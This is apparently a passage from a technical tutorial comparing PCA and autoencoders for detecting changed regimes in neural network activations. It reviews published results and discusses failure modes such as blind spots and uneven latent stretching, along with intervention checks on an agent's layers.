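In an extended version of the paper, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) also trained an autoencoder on these activations, with two layers in each half. Its average AUROC was 82.8%, which is 25 points higher than plain PCA and about one point lower than PCA on scaled vectors. The researchers suggest that the autoencoder did worse than their kernel because it was trained to reconstruct normal images accurately, not to separate them from foreign ones.

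This is the closest thing to a direct test of the question, but it has flaws. The autoencoder's code had 2,048 numbers, as many as its input, so it did not have to compress anything and could in principle have copied every vector. The formula for its training error also uses the unscaled activations. A fairer comparison would give both methods scaled vectors and the same, much smaller latent width. The result shows only that an autoencoder can do far better than a badly prepared PCA, and that a single division per image can achieve about the same.

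The best version of kernel PCA with a fixed kernel reached 91.0%, but most of its advantage came from using the classifier's output to choose training images. This version replaces the random cosines with similarities to 2,048 training images. With images chosen at random, it scored 87.2%, about the same as with the cosines. With the images the classifier was most confident about, it scored 83.8%, no better than scaled PCA. It reached 91.0% only with the images the classifier was least confident about, which probably lie near the edge of the normal cloud, where the cloud's shape matters most for detection. Learning the kernel's parameters from the class labels, instead of setting them by hand, raised the score further to 92.5%.

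The classifier's output was also a strong detector by itself. Energy, a score computed from the outputs for the 1,000 classes, averaged 86.2%, more than PCA on scaled vectors. Someone studying an agent should therefore check whether its action probabilities already reveal the change of regime before compressing activations to detect it.

The network's training also mattered. The 2024 paper includes a second ResNet-50, trained to place images of the same class close together and other images farther away. On this network, PCA on scaled vectors scored 92.2% and the Gaussian kernel scored 92.9%. The kernel's advantage shrank from 3.7 points to 0.6, although the architecture and photographs were the same. Training can leave little room for a nonlinear method to improve on PCA, so results from one network are weak evidence about another.

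For the running example, the most interesting result is a comparison of the four stages of convolutional blocks in ResNet-50. Kernel PCA with scaled vectors and random cosines scored 67.4% after the first stage, 67.5% after the second, 74.7% after the third and 87.5% after the fourth. The last block may not be the best place to look for a displaced coin, because the coin changes position, whereas foreign photographs differ from ImageNet in subject matter, which late layers represent best. Fang and colleagues give no scores for plain PCA or the autoencoder at the earlier stages, so the advantage of a curved compressor there is unknown.

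The tests also support the earlier warning about directions with little variance. Detection by reconstruction error relies entirely on the directions that PCA discards. The fixed-kernel version that reached 91.0% needed enough components to explain more than 99% of the variance in the mapped vectors. The useful differences were evidently in the last 1%, so a plot of the first two or three components would have shown none of them.

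### Human poses

In a test on human movement, PCA did slightly better than an autoencoder of the same latent width. In *STEP*, Micorek, Koziński and Possegger (2026) tried to detect unusual behaviour, such as fighting, in videos. Software located 18 joints of each person in 12 successive frames, giving 432 coordinates. The researchers compressed these to a 48-number code and trained another network, called an energy model, to score how unusual each code was. They compared PCA with an ordinary autoencoder and a variational one on UBnormal, a collection of computer-generated scenes.

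The energy model learned only from normal movements in both versions of the test. The compressor did the same in one version, but learned from both normal and abnormal movements in the other. The table gives the AUROC in percent.

| Compressor | Fitted to normal movements | Fitted to normal and abnormal movements |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Autoencoder | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| Variational autoencoder | 84.9 | 86.2 |

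PCA leads the ordinary autoencoder by only 1.0 point, and each score comes from one training run. Over 20 runs of the main method, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. If the autoencoder versions vary as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so PCA's lead is less than two standard deviations and the autoencoder's improvement of 0.6 points could easily be chance. The variational autoencoder's deficit of 5.6 points is too large to be chance.

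The set-up also favoured PCA in at least one way. Micorek and colleagues chose a width of 48 because it worked best with PCA on separate validation videos, then used the same width for the autoencoders. Width matters because in another test, PCA scored 86.4% with 16 components, 90.4% with 48 and 88.8% with 128. An autoencoder might do best at a different width, perhaps a smaller one.

Scaling may also affect the comparison. The PCA version divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, a step called whitening. Without whitening, its score fell to 88.2%, below the autoencoder's 89.5%. If the autoencoder's codes were not whitened, scaling alone could explain why PCA came out ahead.

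The test shows that PCA can match a nonlinear compressor on joint coordinates, which have plenty of nonlinear structure because joints move in arcs. But joint coordinates are much simpler than convolutional activations, and the test compared the two compressors by how well another network could use their codes.

### Accurate reconstructions far from the normal cloud

Both PCA and autoencoders can reconstruct activations accurately even when these are nothing like the normal ones. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove this for PCA. Take any normal vector $x$, project it onto the retained subspace, and then move it any distance within that subspace:

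$$a = \mu + U_kU_k^\top(x-\mu) + U_k c$$

The vector $a$ lies in the subspace, so PCA reconstructs it exactly, however large $c$ is. If $c$ points away from the normal codes, $a$ can be arbitrarily far from every normal activation and still have zero reconstruction error. The same holds for a linear autoencoder at its optimum, because it makes the same projection.

ReLU autoencoders can behave the same way outside the range of their training data. Suppose two units always have equal activations between 0 and 1. An autoencoder with one latent number can encode them as $z = \mathrm{ReLU}((a_1+a_2)/2)$ and decode $z$ as $(z, z)$. It also reconstructs (100, 100) perfectly. Far enough from the data in a given direction, no more ReLUs switch on or off, so the autoencoder becomes linear there. Bouman and Heskes found regions of low reconstruction error outside the range of the training data when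 they trained small ReLU autoencoders on points in a plane, including points scattered around a parabola.

They also found the problem in a convolutional autoencoder, though it compressed images rather than activations. They trained it on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7 with two latent numbers, then decoded points from across the latent space and measured how well it reconstructed the resulting images. One image, decoded from a point outside the normal codes, resembled none of the three digits. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. With only two latent numbers, the autoencoder could not have learned to copy every image.

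Whether the problem appeared in a run depended on the digits and the random seed. Regions of low error sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Measuring the error on held-out normal frames does not reveal the problem, because those frames lie in the same regions as the training frames.

The obvious remedy when comparing regimes is to measure displacement in the latent space as well as excess error. In the example with two equal units, the code for (100, 100) is 100, although normal codes never exceed 1. Denouden and colleagues tried combining the two measurements on images of digits, and it helped for most digits but not all.

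Other remedies change the autoencoder itself. Bouman and Heskes tried sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs. These reduced extrapolation errors in two dimensions but are harder to train in deep networks. Bouman and Heskes also review a design that stores typical normal codes and rebuilds every input from them. This can limit unwanted reconstruction, but it makes reconstruction much worse overall. Another method adds noise to normal examples and trains the autoencoder to return the originals. It gave promising detection scores, but its inventors did not measure how much of the gain came from less extrapolation.

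A researcher can also search for blind spots directly by decoding many codes and looking for outputs that have a low error but are far from every normal activation. Bouman and Heskes did this with a grid over two latent numbers. A grid with 20 values for each of 16 latent numbers would have about $7 \times 10^{20}$ points, so they propose following the gradient of the error instead, but they did not test this.

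The autoencoder for a convolutional layer receives only vectors that the layer can produce, whereas an image autoencoder can be given any image. A blind spot therefore does no harm if no frame of the game leads to it. The search for blind spots should start from frames, for instance by changing the scenery or moving objects and looking for large changes in the activations that leave the error low.

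### New activations with normal codes

The opposite failure occurs when the encoder gives unfamiliar activations the same codes as normal ones. Micorek and colleagues suspect this is why their autoencoders did worse than PCA. Results improved slightly after training on abnormal movements, which fits this explanation, but the improvement is too small to confirm it for the ordinary autoencoder.

They go too far in taking PCA's unchanged score as proof that PCA avoids the problem. When PCA reduces 4,096 activations to 16 components, a change in any of 4,080 independent directions leaves its code unchanged. Any encoder that shortens its input, linear or not, has to merge some vectors by giving them the same code. PCA does this predictably, but the vectors a nonlinear encoder merges away from its training data depend on the weights it learned.

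Reconstruction error can often reveal the merging. Let $x_0$ be a normal activation vector with code $z_0$, let $x$ be a vector from the changed regime with code $z$, and let $K$ be the largest factor by which the decoder stretches distances. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x-\hat x\| \;\ge\; \|x-x_0\| - \|x_0-\hat x_0\| - K\|z-z_0\|$$

If the codes are identical, the last term is zero. Suppose the two activation vectors are 10 apart and the normal one is 3 from its reconstruction. The changed one must then be at least 7 from its reconstruction, so its squared error is at least 49, compared with 9 for the normal frame. In *STEP*, the energy model received only the codes, so it could not use this difference. Adding the reconstruction error to its score would be a simple test of the explanation.

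The inequality gives no useful guarantee if the change is small compared with normal errors. If the vectors in the example were only 2 apart, the right-hand side would be negative. A displaced coin could well cause such a small change, since it takes up little of the frame.

It is also weak if $K$ is large, meaning the decoder is steep. Bouman and Heskes trained another autoencoder on the digits 0 and 1 and found a small region between the two groups of codes where errors were very low. An image decoded from there mixed features of both digits and had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

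A changed frame whose code falls between groups of normal codes can escape both of the usual measurements, Mahalanobis distance and reconstruction error. Suppose a latent number is close to −1 when the agent runs and close to 1 when it jumps, and the agent does both equally often. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1. A changed frame with the code 0 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no normal frame has a code near it. If the decoder also reconstructs the frame well, both measurements miss it. The distance to the nearest normal code would reveal this frame, and a test that compares whole distributions would detect a regime with many such frames. Neither helps if the new codes lie among the normal ones, which Bouman and Heskes warn can happen.

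Another remedy is an additional fit on both regimes. It is the only remedy the pose experiment tested, and it raised the score by 0.6 points for the ordinary autoencoder and 1.3 points for the variational one.

### Distances that depend on arbitrary stretching

Even if the codes of two regimes are properly separate, the distance between them may mean little. Suppose the activations lie along a curve, and let $s$ be the position along it, measured in activation space. Regimes A, B and C are at $s = 1$, 2 and 3, so neighbouring regimes are equally far apart. One training run might produce the code $z = s^3$ and another $z = \sqrt{s}$. Each decoder can undo its encoder exactly, so both runs can give the same reconstructions.

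| | A | B | C | A to B | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position $s$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Code in one run | 1 | 8 | 27 | 7 | 19 |
| Code in another run | 1 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

In one run C seems much further from B than A is, and in the other C seems nearer. Dividing by the normal standard deviation, as the Mahalanobis distance does, scales both gaps by the same factor, so it cannot correct this.

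The cause is that the decoder stretches different parts of the latent space by different amounts. If $J(z)$ is the matrix of its derivatives at $z$, a small step $\delta$ in the latent space changes the reconstruction by a squared distance of about

$$\delta^\top J(z)^\top J(z)\,\delta$$

For PCA, the decoder's Jacobian $J$ is the matrix $U_k$ everywhere and $U_k^\top U_k$ is the identity, so a step of length 1 in the code always moves the reconstruction by a distance of 1. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, so plots of its codes can make groups look tight or far apart when their activations are not.

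One remedy is to measure distances after decoding. Choose a path of codes $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_T$ from one regime to the other and add up the steps between their reconstructions:

$$L = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \| p_\theta(z_{t+1}) - p_\theta(z_t) \|$$

With small steps, this gives 1 for both gaps in both training runs. With more than one latent number, a straight path may cross regions where the decoder had no training data and produces nonsense, so it is safer to route the path through the codes of real frames. If the direct distance is enough, the researcher can compare the two regimes' mean reconstructions or mean activations instead of using latent distances.

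There is little evidence that these remedies work. Chen and Fuge's limit on how much the decoder can stretch distances ensures that nearby codes have similar reconstructions, but it doesn't prevent distant codes from having similar reconstructions. In a more direct test, removing whitening lowered the pose detector's score by 2.2 points on UBnormal and 0.8 on a collection of real videos. However, that detector is unusually sensitive to scale because it adds the same amount of noise to every latent number during training. The test also used PCA codes, which a linear rescaling can correct, so it does not show that whitening would repair the uneven stretching of a nonlinear code.

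### Structure from the data or from the network

PCA and autoencoders both describe the activations a network produced for a particular set of frames. If the frames differ between regimes, the activations will usually differ too, even in a network that has learned nothing. The curve or cluster that either method finds may therefore reflect the frames and reveal little about how the network computes its output.

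Two examples support this. The moving bright pixel produces a curved cloud even in a linear network, and McInroe and colleagues found orderly activations in an untrained policy network.

Despite this objection, the activations still carry information about the network. Fang and colleagues gave the same photographs to two ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. PCA on scaled vectors detected foreign images with an AUROC of 83.9% in one and 92.2% in the other, so part of the structure came from what the networks had learned. This does not show that the networks use that structure, because the difference could lie entirely in directions that the next layer multiplies by zero.

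Interventions can settle this more directly, because they change the activations and leave the frame alone. Suppose $x$ is the activation vector for a frame with the coin at the end of the level, and $x'$ is the vector for the same game state with the coin moved. Their reconstructions are $\hat x$ and $\hat x'$. The researcher adds the difference that the compressor has captured to the original vector:

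$$x^* = x + (\hat x' - \hat x)$$

The remaining layers $h$ then run on $x^*$. If the compressor has captured the whole effect of the coin, $x^*$ equals $x'$. The outputs can turn out in several ways:

- If $h(x')$ differs from $h(x)$ and $h(x^*)$ is close to $h(x')$, the captured difference is enough to produce the change in the agent's output.
- If $h(x')$ differs from $h(x)$ but $h(x^*)$ does not, the compressor has missed what the network uses.
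- If $h(x')$ and $h(x)$ are the same although the codes clearly differ, the layer registers the coin but its position does not affect the output in this state.

The CoinRun agent's behaviour would suggest the last result for its policy. The researcher should also add random vectors of the same length as $\hat x' - \hat x$ as a control, since almost any large enough perturbation may change the output.

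Hilton and colleagues used an intervention of this general kind when they disabled the buzzsaw direction, as did Lampinen and colleagues when they shifted activations along a low-variance direction. Both studies show that interventions can connect structure in the activations to behaviour, but they used linear directions, so they don't show that an autoencoder finds better structure to intervene on.

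An intervention can also mislead if it creates activations that the layer would never normally produce. Suppose normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1. The straight line between two opposite points passes through the centre, which is at a distance of 1 from every normal activation. The later layers were not trained on such vectors, so a strange output there would be weak evidence of how the network normally works. PCA can represent the circle with two components, but moving along either one leaves the circle. If an autoencoder has learned the circle, changing its code can move the activation around it, as long as the decoder does not produce impossible patterns between neighbouring codes, like the two half-bright spots in the earlier example. A researcher can check for this by comparing each altered vector's distance from the nearest real activation with the usual distance between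 real activations.
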